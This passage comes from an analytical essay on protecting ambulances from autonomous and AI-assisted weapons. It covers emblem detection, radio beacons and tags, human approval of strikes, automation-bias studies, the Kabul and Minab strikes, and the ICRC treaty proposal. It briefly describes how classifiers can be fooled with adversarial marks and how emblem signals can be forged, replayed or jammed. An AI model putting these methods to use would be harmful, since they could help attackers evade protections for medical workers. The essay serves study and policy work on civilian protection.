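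The lifeboat is the better guide to how the tape would work on an ambulance, because an ambulance roof is only about two metres wide and a cross on it has to be visible in all weathers. The tape also works best when it faces the sky, so a cross on the side of a vehicle will show up less well than one on the roof. Loye still considers the tape essential for medical vehicles wherever armies use infrared cameras, and that seems right when people decide the strikes. The tape is cheap and needs no agreement with the enemy. But an autonomous weapon will not respond to the cross, however visible it is, unless somebody has programmed the weapon to recognise it.

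### A beacon, a database and a radio tag

Hinck and colleagues, whose work the German defence ministry funded, propose an emblem that weapons could detect by radio as well as by camera. Their most detailed scheme is for a hospital. A radar beacon on the site continuously broadcasts its position and a secure code. An approaching weapon receives the broadcast, works out its own position by satellite navigation, and checks a database to see whether a protected site is recorded there and whether the code is genuine. It then contacts a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag at the hospital, a small device that transmits stored data when it receives the right signal. If the tag responds, the weapon breaks off the attack and leaves the protected zone.

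The beacon might give up to 30 seconds' warning, depending on the distance. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 7.5 kilometres in that time. The tag's reply comes much later. Tags with their own power supply have ranges from a few metres to several kilometres. A two-kilometre range would leave the missile eight seconds to turn away, and a 100-metre range would leave less than half a second. A SMArt 155 submunition hanging from a parachute cannot turn away, so it would have to hold fire and destroy itself.

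The database check also needs a working data link. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a human controller could decide if the link fails, but a drone without a link is also cut off from its controller. The drone could carry a copy of the database from launch, which would be enough for a hospital that has been in the same place for years.

Because an ambulance moves, the database could hold only its last reported position. At 60 kilometres an hour, an ambulance can travel five kilometres in five minutes, so a weapon with a five-minute-old report would have to avoid striking anything within five kilometres of that position. No army would accept a restriction covering about 79 square kilometres. Reports every ten seconds would cut the radius to about 170 metres, but the ambulance would have to transmit almost constantly and the weapon would have to receive every update.

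Hinck and colleagues accept that the hospital scheme does not work for mobile units, and suggest short-range RFID tags for armoured ambulances. A drone flying at 30 metres per second towards a tag with a range of 500 metres would have about 17 seconds to query it and turn away, which seems feasible for slow weapons. But without the position check, the weapon has to rely on the tag alone.

### Sparing whatever carries no tag

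The other proposal for mobile units is to mark weapons instead of the protected units. Manufacturers would put RFID tags in all weapons, including rifles, and an autonomous weapon would treat any unit without a tag as protected. This is attractive because it fits the legal presumption of civilian status. A bus driver or a paramedic would not have to do anything to stay safe.

The tagging scheme would require every manufacturer of portable weapons to fit tags that use an agreed frequency, and every army to fit them to the weapons it already has. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on all nations being willing to take part. They also note that an enemy could use the tags to track soldiers, but argue that other technologies already make this possible.

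Soldiers seem to have more reason to defeat the tags than that reply suggests. An army would be asking its own troops to carry tags that make them targets, and a soldier who removed the tag from a rifle, or wrapped it in metal foil, would not be targeted by any autonomous weapon that follows the rule. Steel also blocks radio waves, so an armoured carrier full of tagged rifles might appear to have none.

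The scheme could also expose ambulances to attack. An ambulance keeps its protection when it carries medics' own light weapons or rifles taken from the wounded, but each of these would have a tag. An autonomous weapon would then need another way to recognise an ambulance, which is the problem the tags were supposed to solve.

### Software that can only refuse

Software can search a weapon's camera images for the existing emblem, so the ambulance needs no new equipment. *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) proposes building such software into weapons solely to call off attacks. People would choose the target as they do now. If the weapon then unexpectedly detected a red cross, a protected site or a person surrendering, it would abort the attack.

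Galliott and Scholz use the term "minimally-just" AI for software that can only block attacks on a short list of protected things. "Maximally-just" AI would work out what force is ethically permissible. Their example is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which has to assess matters such as proportionality, the balance between military advantage and harm to civilians. They argue that a short list of things never to attack is much easier to program, and that software that can only block attacks cannot start an unlawful one by itself.

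In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) consider an arrangement in which the operator and the software each judge whether an object is protected, and the strike goes ahead only if both conclude that it is not. A real ambulance is therefore hit only if both fail to recognise it as protected, while a real military target is spared if either mistakes it for a protected object. Devitt and colleagues describe the software as a safety net that does not reduce what a person would do.

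That may be too optimistic, because people can become less careful when they expect software to catch their mistakes. Suppose operators alone fail to recognise 10% of ambulances. Software that independently catches 60% of those misses would reduce the rate to 4%. But if operators relied on the software and their own misses doubled to 20%, the combined miss rate would be 8%, which would remove most of the benefit.

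No operator looks at the particular target of an autonomous weapon, so if the software fails to recognise an ambulance, nobody is there to catch the mistake. Even an imperfect veto is better than none, because it gives an armoured ambulance that fits a target profile some chance of escaping an attack that would otherwise be certain.

The word "unexpectedly" limits the software's veto to protected objects that planners did not already know about. Galliott and Scholz want this limit so that fighters cannot shield a known military site by painting a cross on it. But the limit also disables the veto when planners know about an object and have wrongly concluded that it is a legitimate target, for example because they think an ambulance is carrying fighters.

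### How far away can software see a red cross?

Devitt and colleagues illustrated the method by running a widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, on video of a mobile military hospital. It drew boxes around tents and trucks, and smaller boxes around the red crosses on them. If a cross's box lies inside a truck's box, software can use simple reasoning to infer that the cross is on the truck. The illustration shows that the method can work in daylight at fairly close range, but it includes no accuracy figures. Riotact (2023) quotes Christine Boshuijzen-Van Burken, a researcher at UNSW Canberra, on similar software that recognises the red cross and red crescent as well as weapons and tanks.

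Image resolution sets an upper limit. Rearranging the pixel formula from the thermal-image tests gives the greatest distance at which the arm of a cross still covers n pixels:

R = w / (nθ)

where w is the width of the arm and θ is again the angle per pixel. On the one-metre boards from the Red Cross trials, the arms were 20 centimetres wide. If software needs two pixels across an arm and each pixel covers a quarter of a milliradian, it can recognise the cross at up to 400 metres. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers that in about 13 seconds. A cross with arms twice as wide, or a lens with twice the magnification, would double both figures. Mud, smoke, or a bad angle would reduce them.

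The software may also be vulnerable to deliberate tampering. Galliott and Scholz discuss two experiments on stop signs, whose red and white markings somewhat resemble the emblem. In one, researchers added marks that looked like ordinary wear, and a classifier labelled every sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. In the other, a different team put a detector in front of the classifier, as a real system would, and the combined system recognised the altered signs every time. The second result is encouraging, but both experiments used road signs and are now about nine years old. Galliott and Scholz want further work, and suggest publishing the software and training images so that others can look for weaknesses.

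### A test that a targeting system could fail

A 2026 Just Security article argued that the US Defense Department should require targeting algorithms to recognise protective emblems. The department's testers would run pass/fail trials to check that an algorithm does not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. Before using a system, commanders would have to confirm that it had been validated for the aid organisations and civilian conditions in their region. The ICRC would set up a working group on training data and standards.

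According to the article, the department has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, requires a legal review, which is a more general check. The article's claim about the software is more tentative, that emblems "appear to be absent" from military training data. Outsiders cannot confirm this, which is a reason for a test with published results.

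The requirement would have to name the sensor, the distance, the size of the emblem and the weather, much as the Red Cross did in its own trials. Otherwise, a system could pass by recognising every emblem on clean ambulances in sunshine, yet recognise none through a thermal camera at night. By the same rule of thumb as for false alarms, testers would need about 300 independent trials without a miss to be 95% confident that the system misses no more than 1% of emblems.

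The proposal has a clear advantage over beacons because it uses the emblem that ambulances already carry. Just Security criticises plans for a next-generation emblem because their technical demands would hold back adoption. A weapon without a camera, such as a mine that detects engines by sound, would fail the test however good its software was. A government that took the test seriously would have to keep such a weapon away from places where ambulances drive.

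### The Red Cross's digital emblem

The ICRC is also developing a "digital emblem", which is easily confused with these plans. It marks computer systems, such as a hospital's servers, so that an attacker who breaks into a network can see that the law protects them. The University of Bonn (2022) describes an international study, commissioned by the ICRC, of the emblem's opportunities and risks.

A drone's camera cannot detect a digital mark on a server. Hinck and colleagues complained in 2024 that discussion after cyber attacks on hospitals had focused on protection in cyberspace and overlooked the visible emblem. The closest equivalent for road vehicles is the Whiteflag Protocol, a separate project that provides an open standard for messages about protected people and objects. Devitt and colleagues suggested that it could run on beacons and on transponders in cars. They rated its technical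 readiness at level 5 out of 9, meaning that it worked but still needed operational trials.

### False crosses and forged signals

Fighters already misuse the emblem, and a signal that automatically stops an attack would be more tempting to misuse than a painted cross. Hinck and colleagues point out that even a short pause while a person checks a suspicious signal could give the other side time to shoot down the weapon.

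Misuse of this kind is perfidy, the crime of exploiting an enemy's respect for legal protection, but a ban does not stop everyone. Galliott and Scholz suggest logging every aborted attack and checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Devitt and colleagues add that good software would detect the outline of a tank beneath a red cross and treat the two as conflicting. This works for a tank but works badly for an M113, because a vehicle with that combat hull and a red cross may really be an ambulance.

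Technology offers a better defence against forged radio signals. Hinck and colleagues propose digital certificates, files that a trusted organisation signs so that others can verify them, as web browsers do with websites. The ICRC could issue them and revoke those of anyone who cheats. Devitt and colleagues prefer a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. The central system looks simpler because the emblem already has one neutral guardian. However, its certificates take up one to two kilobytes and a passive RFID tag holds about one, so engineers would have to shrink them.

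Even if an ambulance's broadcast is signed, a fighter could record it and replay it from an ammunition lorry. The usual defence is for the weapon to send a new random number each time, which the ambulance's transmitter must sign with a secret key, so that a recording of an earlier answer fails. A stolen ambulance would still answer correctly until the ICRC revoked its certificate, and a drone without a data link would not receive the revocation.

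Jamming can also block a genuine ambulance's beacon. An enemy might do this deliberately, but the jammers that the ambulance's own side uses to protect troops from drones could also accidentally block a beacon a few metres away.

### Beacons that lead attackers to the medics

A medical post close to the front often depends on not being noticed, and a beacon would reveal both the post and the troops it serves. Hinck and colleagues therefore advise against long-range transmitters on mobile units. A tag that transmits only when a weapon signals it reveals less, though an enemy could send the same signal to search for ambulances. Whiteflag can encrypt its messages so that only chosen parties can read them, but a direction finder may still locate the transmitter. The sender also faces an awkward choice, because those parties have to include the enemy whose weapons are the danger.

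Some attackers want to find ambulances in order to hit them. Devitt and colleagues cite New York Times investigations that found Russia and Syria had intentionally attacked protected medical facilities. No emblem can restrain such attackers, and a precise electronic one would help them aim. Devitt and colleagues concede that awareness is useless without the intention to obey the law, but argue that a permanent record of who received which message would make it harder to plead ignorance afterwards. Such a record may help prosecutors, but it would do little to protect an ambulance crew from a deliberate attack.

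Better marking helps most when the attacker wants to avoid hitting ambulances. An analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, caused by forces that reviewed every strike for legality, reportedly attributed the vast majority to human error. People decided on most of these strikes. The findings suggest that mistakes are common enough to be worth preventing, even if some attackers will always ignore the emblem. Medical services could reasonably switch a beacon on or off depending on the enemy they face, and Article 1 of the annex already lets the competent authorities regulate how detectable their signals are.

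### Old weapons and unmarked vehicles

The beacon scheme would require armies to refit existing weapons with receivers or retire them. Hinck and colleagues doubt that all manufacturers and governments would cooperate. Costs would vary widely between weapons. A drone that already has a camera and a small computer might need only new software, although its limited processor would have to run the emblem check alongside its other tasks. An existing shell with infrared and radar sensors would need new hardware, and nobody can refit a mine already buried beside a road. Galliott and Scholz argue that sharing the software freely would reduce the cost and put pressure on companies that left it out.

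Even a perfect emblem detector would not protect most civilian vehicles. Buses, delivery vans and family cars are not allowed to carry the red cross, and many aid organisations use their own logos, which have no special legal status. If 500 civilian vehicles pass through an area and five of them are marked ambulances, the detector would protect 1% of the traffic. Just Security calls emblem recognition an achievable first step and does not claim that it would end civilian harm.

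Software that looks for emblems could do harm if designers or commanders came to treat a missing emblem as evidence that a vehicle was a target. It is safest as an extra check that can stop an attack, used after the weapon or its controller has established on other grounds that the vehicle is military.

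## What a person needs to know before approving a strike

An emblem detector cannot protect every vehicle, but if a weapon needs a person's approval to fire, its controller still has a chance to catch a mistake. Suppose the controller's screen shows the alert "armoured vehicle, 0.91", but the vehicle is an ambulance. This weapon is not autonomous, because a person decides whether it fires. People also made that decision in all the real strikes described below.

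The alert does not show the controller which kind of error the software has made. If the ambulance is a converted van, the software has made a class error, which a sharper picture might reveal. If it is an armoured ambulance, the software has made a status error, and the controller needs information about the context.

### Eight checks and how each can fail

| Information | How it could reveal the ambulance | How it could fail |
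|---|---|---|
| Close visible-light view | Shows a red cross, blue lamps or people loading stretchers | Darkness, mud, a bad angle, or trees in the way |
| Second sensor | Picks up a difference that the first one missed | An armoured ambulance gives it the same readings as a troop carrier |
| Recent route and stops | Show trips between the front and a hospital | Tracking began too late, or switched to another vehicle |
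| Nearby medical posts | Explain why the vehicle is waiting there | The post is new, or its staff keep its position secret |
| Notified movements | Match the vehicle to one on a list | The crew gave no notice, or the notice never reached the controller |
| Age of the data | Warns that a map or image may be out of date | The date on the screen is when someone copied the file |
| Other candidate labels | Show that the software almost chose "lorry" | The software has no label for ambulances |
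| Known errors at this range and in this weather | Show that the software often mislabels vans in rain | Nobody tested it in rain |

People can misread even good footage on a poor screen. In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, the US-led coalition killed a child whom its personnel had mistaken for "an unknown heavy object" that someone was dragging. Airwars, which studied the declassified records, reports that reviewers recognised the object as a smaller person when they played the footage on a 62-inch high-definition television.

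A second sensor helps most if it measures something different. A second thermal camera will usually miss a painted cross just as the first did, but a visible-light camera on another drone might show it in daylight if it faces the marked side of the vehicle.

The route is useful only if it belongs to the vehicle on the screen. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) call it "misassociation" when forces wrongly attach information about a real target to civilians. This can happen when a suspect's car and a family's car pass under the same bridge and the operator follows the wrong one out. They suggest software that warns the operator when tracking seems to have switched to a different vehicle.

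A controller can easily put too much trust in the other labels the software lists. If a display shows "armoured vehicle 0.91, lorry 0.06, bulldozer 0.03", the controller can see that the top label might be wrong. But in many classifiers the scores have to add up to one, so a vehicle of an unfamiliar type still gets a full set of scores for familiar types. If nobody trained the software on ambulances, "ambulance" cannot appear on the list.

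Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes Arthur Holland Michel's report for a UN research institute on data problems in military systems. Soldiers can watch for a camera confusing trees with people if tests have revealed that mistake, but if an error never came up in testing, they have no reason to suspect it until after the shooting. In an example from October 2020, an executive at a military sensor company boasted that an algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same demonstration, the software marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets.

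### How stops at a hospital change the odds

In the earlier example of mixed traffic, the alerts covered an average of 4.75 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones. Before checking anything else, the controller should therefore assume that an alert has about a 32% chance (4.75 in 14.75) of being a military target. This is consistent with the 0.91 on the screen, which measures how well the image fits the class, because the 32% also reflects how few vehicles on the road are military.

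Now the controller learns that the vehicle has stopped repeatedly at a hospital, and that such stops are 20 times likelier for an ambulance than for a military target. Bayes' rule is easiest to use here with odds, the ratio of the two probabilities:

odds after = odds before × P(stops | military) / P(stops | ambulance)

(4.75 / 10) × (1 / 20) ≈ 0.024

Odds of 0.024 to 1 mean a probability of about 2%. One fact about the vehicle's activity that day has changed the probability far more than a rise in the score from 0.91 to 0.95 is likely to.

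The calculation assumes that all ten civilian vehicles are ambulances. If only one is, and the other nine stop at hospitals as rarely as military vehicles do, the chance of a military target is

4.75 / (4.75 + 20 + 9) ≈ 14%

and the chance that the vehicle is the ambulance is about 59%. The controller should still refuse, but with less certainty about what the vehicle is.

The factor of 20 is also an assumption, and someone would have to establish it by observing both kinds of vehicle in the area. Troop carriers often take wounded soldiers to hospital. If ambulances were only twice as likely as troop carriers to stop at a hospital, the probability of a military target would fall only to 19%. The controller also can't simply multiply in another factor for a medical post beside the hospital, because that would count much the same evidence twice.

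Tracking errors quickly weaken the evidence from hospital stops. If 60% of ambulances and 3% of military targets make repeated stops at hospitals, the stops are 20 times as common among ambulances. But if there is a 10% chance that the tracker has swapped an ambulance and a military target, the stops appear in the records of 54.3% of ambulances and 8.7% of military targets. The factor drops from 20 to about 6, and the chance that a vehicle with these stops in its record is a military target rises from 2% to 7%.

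The absence of a notice is weaker evidence than it may feel. If 80% of ambulance crews notify their movements and half of those notices reach the controller, there will be no notice on the screen for 60% of ambulances. With ten ambulances among the alerts, the chance of a military target then rises only from 32% to

4.75 / (4.75 + 10 × 0.6) ≈ 44%

A brigade that has received no message about a convoy, as happened in Gaza, may assume that no convoy is there. The reliability of that assumption depends on every person in the chain that relays the messages.

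### The last kilometre

Checking all of this takes time, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds. If the radio link fails 500 metres from the target, nobody can abort the strike during the last 18 seconds. An ambulance driving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 300 metres in that time, so one that was out of view when the link failed could reach the target before the drone does.

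The controller cannot use all of the first 18 seconds either. If the video arrives one second late, and the controller needs five seconds to recognise an emblem and two more to send the abort command, the emblem has to be recognisable from about 720 metres away. With the example camera in the section on emblems, software could make out a one-metre cross only within 400 metres, after the link had been lost.

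A longer lens or a higher relay antenna would help, and some drones can circle while someone asks a question, but asking takes far longer than looking at the video. Troops at Barisha fired about a minute after they noticed the van, and in Gaza, Israeli personnel could not reach the charity in half an hour. A controller therefore has to check the route, the medical posts and the notices before launch, and can do little in the last seconds except look at the video.

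### Eight hours over Kabul

More time does not guarantee a better decision. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike on a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul killed ten civilians. US forces were evacuating people from the city's airport, where an Islamic State suicide bombing days earlier had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans, according to The Washington Times (2021). Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the operators believed the car was carrying Islamic State fighters and explosives.

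The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The strike also killed three of his children, Zamir (20), Faisal (16) and Farzad (10), and a cousin, Naser (30). CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, names the other five as Arwin, Benyamin, Hayat, Malika and Somaya, aged two to seven.

As many as six Reaper drones had followed the car for eight hours, according to the geography blog Geographical Imaginations (2023). The commander of a strike cell in Qatar had the authority to order such strikes, but the ground commander at the airport, Major General Christopher Donahue, gave the final approval.

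Airwars describes how the people watching Ahmadi interpreted what he did that day, drawing on a partly redacted military inquiry that The New York Times had obtained. An official told the inquiry that the driver had loaded the car "carefully" and "gingerly", and that this contributed to the decision to strike. Ahmadi was collecting water, as he did on many working days. His driving around the city also counted against him, though he was running errands.

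The car also stopped at the aid organisation's office. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that the US military looks for visits to suspected enemy locations when it tracks a vehicle, but had no matching process for visits that suggest the driver is harmless. The hospital calculation used both kinds of evidence. Here, analysts could raise the odds that the car was a threat each time it went somewhere suspicious, but no routine step required them to lower the odds when it went somewhere innocent.

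Long surveillance can make this kind of error worse because it gives an analyst more ordinary acts to misread. Suppose a car has a one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying a bomb, and an analyst sees ten ordinary acts and thinks each is twice as likely from a bomber. Together, the acts multiply the analyst's odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, raising the estimated chance to about 50%. If aid workers do the same things just as often as bombers, the true chance is still one in a thousand.

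Sharper video could have revealed the children, but it could not have shown whether a closed container held water or explosives. The inquiry noted that the video feed had obscured civilians and that trees and a courtyard overhang had limited the view. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites the Air Force inspector general's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video played a role.

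The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, presented the main findings in November 2021. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. His team interviewed 29 people and found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes his description of an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

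Part of the breakdown was in communication between the people watching the video and the people deciding whether to strike. The support teams that operated the drones could give the strike cell more context only through a secure chat, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Careful study of the footage showed a child at the compound two minutes before launch, but Said thought analysts working in real time could easily have missed the child. He also thought better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike, according to an Associated Press report carried by The Truth International.

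Said recommended better sharing of information, a better assessment of whether civilians are present, and a procedure to counter confirmation bias. Just Security calls these solutions fairly modest and notes that they apply only to self-defence strikes against imminent threats. It also contrasts General McKenzie's statement that "this was not a rushed strike" with Said's conclusion that the timeline made careful analysis difficult. Both can be true, because eight hours is a long time to watch a car but may be too short to identify its driver if nobody is assigned to do so.

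A service member told the inquiry that the explosions after the strike were massive, which at first seemed to confirm that there was a bomb, but officials later thought a propane or gas tank was more likely. Cooper and Schmitt (2021) report that the Pentagon first acknowledged the error a week after a New York Times investigation of video evidence challenged its account.

Just Security's article on emblem recognition calls it a "very real possibility" that an algorithm matched the car to a pattern from earlier car bombings. The article offers no evidence for this and concedes that nobody outside the military can know how it selected the car. The military apparently did not use Maven for this strike. The Pentagon has classified both Said's full report and a separate evaluation, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022), so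 outsiders cannot settle the question.

### How often people misidentify civilians

Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who called the Barisha strike a misidentification, has spent years studying such cases at CNA, an American research organisation. Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half the cases in which the US military killed civilians in Afghanistan, the people it had identified as the target were themselves civilians. The military had long assumed that the victims were bystanders near a valid target.

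Preventing harm to civilians near a target requires different measures from preventing civilians from being mistaken for a target. A smaller warhead or a more accurate missile protects people near a target, but if the target is an ambulance, a more accurate missile is more likely to hit it. Lewis and Ilachinski argue that the measures forces took between 2006 and 2008 failed to stop the rise in civilian harm because they were based on the wrong assumption about how civilians were being harmed.

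They divide misidentification into misassociation and "misperception", in which forces judge civilians to be a threat based on their appearance, behaviour or other information. The Kabul strike was a misperception, and a strike in Raqqa in December 2016 that killed at least seven civilians apparently was too. The coalition had watched the building for six hours and wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests, according to Airwars. Another strike, in May 2017, targeted a vehicle because of its speed. Reviewers who watched footage from after the strike quickly recognised the two dead as children.

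The figure of about half counts incidents in Afghanistan, not deaths, and does not separate out vehicles or strikes in which software raised the alert. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* draws on more than 2,000 incidents from 20 years of operations and finds 12 pathways to civilian harm, so misidentification is only part of the problem.

The figure may also be too low, because analysts can study only the incidents they know about. The US-led coalition against Islamic State has admitted causing 1,437 civilian casualties, whereas Airwars has counted at least 8,198 civilian deaths. If a military mistakes civilians for fighters and never learns otherwise, it will record their deaths as a success. The error is easier to recognise when a strike hits a real target and also kills a civilian nearby.

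Forces can reduce such errors once they know the cause. In the first half of 2005, US forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties at checkpoints and around convoys, often by firing at vehicles that seemed threatening. Casualties dropped significantly after the forces changed their tactics in the middle of that year. In Afghanistan, new guidance for air strikes and checkpoints, along with other measures, reduced civilian harm by 20% within a year. The measures addressed several causes of harm, so it is unclear from that figure how many misidentifications they prevented.

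### A note about a school in Minab

A fact that would stop a strike can be in one computer system but missing from the one the controller uses. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited by Livingstone. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter.

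In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone started it in this case.

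The Maven system helped to select targets in that war, but the published evidence does not show that AI caused this error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said people were at fault. A faster or more accurate classifier working from the same database would still have listed the site as a naval facility. An ambulance position that is only ten minutes old can mislead a controller in the same way.

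### Do people follow a machine's wrong advice?

The Minab database was wrong, but reviewers could not have known that from the database alone. Even with better information, a controller may accept a bad alert because of automation bias, or too much trust in the machine. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence systems were involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to identification errors by the system and partly to an established practice of defaulting to its automated settings.

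They tested the tendency on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft with some features partly or fully hidden, with either 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave a recommendation, and participants could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether the teammate had finished testing and training, and whether the recommendation was right.

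Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 19% for people least familiar with AI, rose to 29% in the middle of the scale and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI may make people overconfident in it. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

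Changing an answer can be reasonable, however. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The study is therefore better evidence of what makes people follow a machine's advice than of how often they follow it when they should not.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring that. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages seem to include trials with correct advice. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong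 advice, adjusted for practice scores and other differences, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

The higher pair of figures is more relevant to the ambulance, because the alert is misleading. If controllers behaved like the cadets, about one wrong alert in 12 would change the mind of someone who could have identified the vehicle correctly. But the cadets had looked at the aircraft and answered before they received any advice. A controller who first sees the vehicle inside a box labelled "armoured vehicle" has no earlier answer to stick to, so the real rate could well be higher.

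Both groups also apparently rejected correct advice in about 44% to 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine too much, but the figure is probably inflated. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. Yet 702 people each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of them, which gives roughly 1,580 trials, almost the same as the published count of 1,592. This suggests the count includes trials in which the participant had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

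The comparison between the cadets and the public is limited. The cadets scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the public, though the difference in following wrong advice remained after adjustment for this. The two surveys were three years apart, and nobody's life depended on the answers. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the machine has raised no alarm. For example, someone might assume that an ambulance has no red cross because the emblem detector has not reported one.

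People may find it hardest to question a machine that is nearly always right. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. A controller who has seen 200 correct alerts has little practice in spotting a wrong one, such as an ambulance flagged as a military target.

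### Whether approval can be more than a formality

Some of this evidence favours richer displays and slower approval. The reviewers of the Ramadi strike recognised a child when they used a better screen. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had finished its testing, so at least some users respond to information about reliability. A display could show that the software has never been tested on vans in rain, and a careful controller might then discount the 0.91.

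Lewis and Ilachinski recommend "tactical patience", using any available time to gather information and question earlier assumptions. They also suggest software that warns of protected emblems or of civilians moving into the target area. For the Kabul strike, they imagine an automatic pause when such an alert appears, which would have given someone a chance to look for the child.

More information on the screen can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues report that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. They cite Romeo and Conti (2025), who report that automation bias falls most when the design makes people check the machine's output independently. In the ambulance example, the screen could hide the label until the controller has described the vehicle and its recent stops. This takes time, but it makes the controller's task more like that of the cadets, who made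 their own judgment first.

Critics doubt that armies will allow the time. The Decoder reports that the AI in Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran. Kahn and colleagues describe an American army corps that used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of an earlier targeting cell with more than 2,000. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift and did nothing but review 1,000 targets, each target would get

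20 × 12 × 60 / 1,000 ≈ 14 minutes

of one person's time. The two figures come from different operations, so this is only an illustration. Fourteen minutes might be enough to compare a building with recent satellite images. It would rarely be enough to find out where a vehicle has been all day and telephone a hospital.

Pressure can shorten a review even when no rule requires it. The Intercept's *Attachment 3-2*, a US military record of a strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child, calls time the biggest factor and describes analysts' "perceived pressure" to finish quickly. It recommends reminding them before each shift that "accuracy is more important than speed". Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that habitual use of AI targeting systems can make civilian harm seem normal.

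Mistakes can also happen when there is plenty of time to decide. In Kabul, the watchers had eight hours and still reached the wrong conclusion. An extra hour will not protect the people in a vehicle if commanders have decided that weak evidence is enough. In the case of Lavender, an Israeli system that searched for suspected fighters, Kahn and colleagues point to the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on each target are probably incorrect.

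The critics are probably right about approval at high speed, but the advocates of patience are right that the outcome is not inevitable. Extra time helps if someone uses it to look for evidence that the vehicle is civilian and can stop the strike. An army could give one team member that job and require an answer on the route, the medical posts and the notices before anyone approves an attack on a vehicle. It would then have to accept fewer strikes or hire more people.

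An army can test whether approval is a formality by counting how often its controllers refuse a strike. In the traffic example, about two in three alerts are for civilian vehicles, so controllers who approve 95% of alerts must be missing most of the mistakes. The army could also slip recorded images of ambulances into training sessions and count how many its controllers refuse to attack.

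## Limits on where and against what such weapons may be used

An autonomous weapon has no controller who can refuse a particular strike, so people have to prevent its mistakes through its design and their choice of where and when to use it. The Red Cross wants a treaty that restricts both. Supporters and critics of such a treaty argue mostly from hypothetical uses, not real strikes.

### The Red Cross's proposal

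In its March 2026 wording, the ICRC asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people directly. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons in four ways.

| Subject | Wording |
|---|---|
| Targets | "only target objects that are military objectives by nature" |
| Time, area and number of strikes | "limits on the duration, scale and geographic scope of operation" |
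| Surroundings | "situations where civilians or civilian objects are not present" |
| Human control | "effective human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation", or self-destruction where necessary |

The ICRC's position on where such weapons may be used has become firmer. An earlier version gave using them only where no civilians are present as an example of a possible limit, introduced by "such as". The 2026 paper replaces "such as" with "namely", which makes this the limit itself.

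Tanks, armoured personnel carriers, military radars and warships are military by nature. Other objects become targets only through their location, purpose or use. A hotel where troops are staying for the night is one example, and no target profile can include the moment when the troops leave.

### Why civilian traffic matters

Users of an autonomous weapon have to be satisfied, before they activate it, that every strike it might carry out would be lawful. Civilian traffic makes that much harder, because the same software that is mostly right among military vehicles can be mostly wrong among civilian ones. If a weapon can strike everything that fits its target profile, the expected number of strikes on civilian vehicles is

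E = f (ρA + qT)

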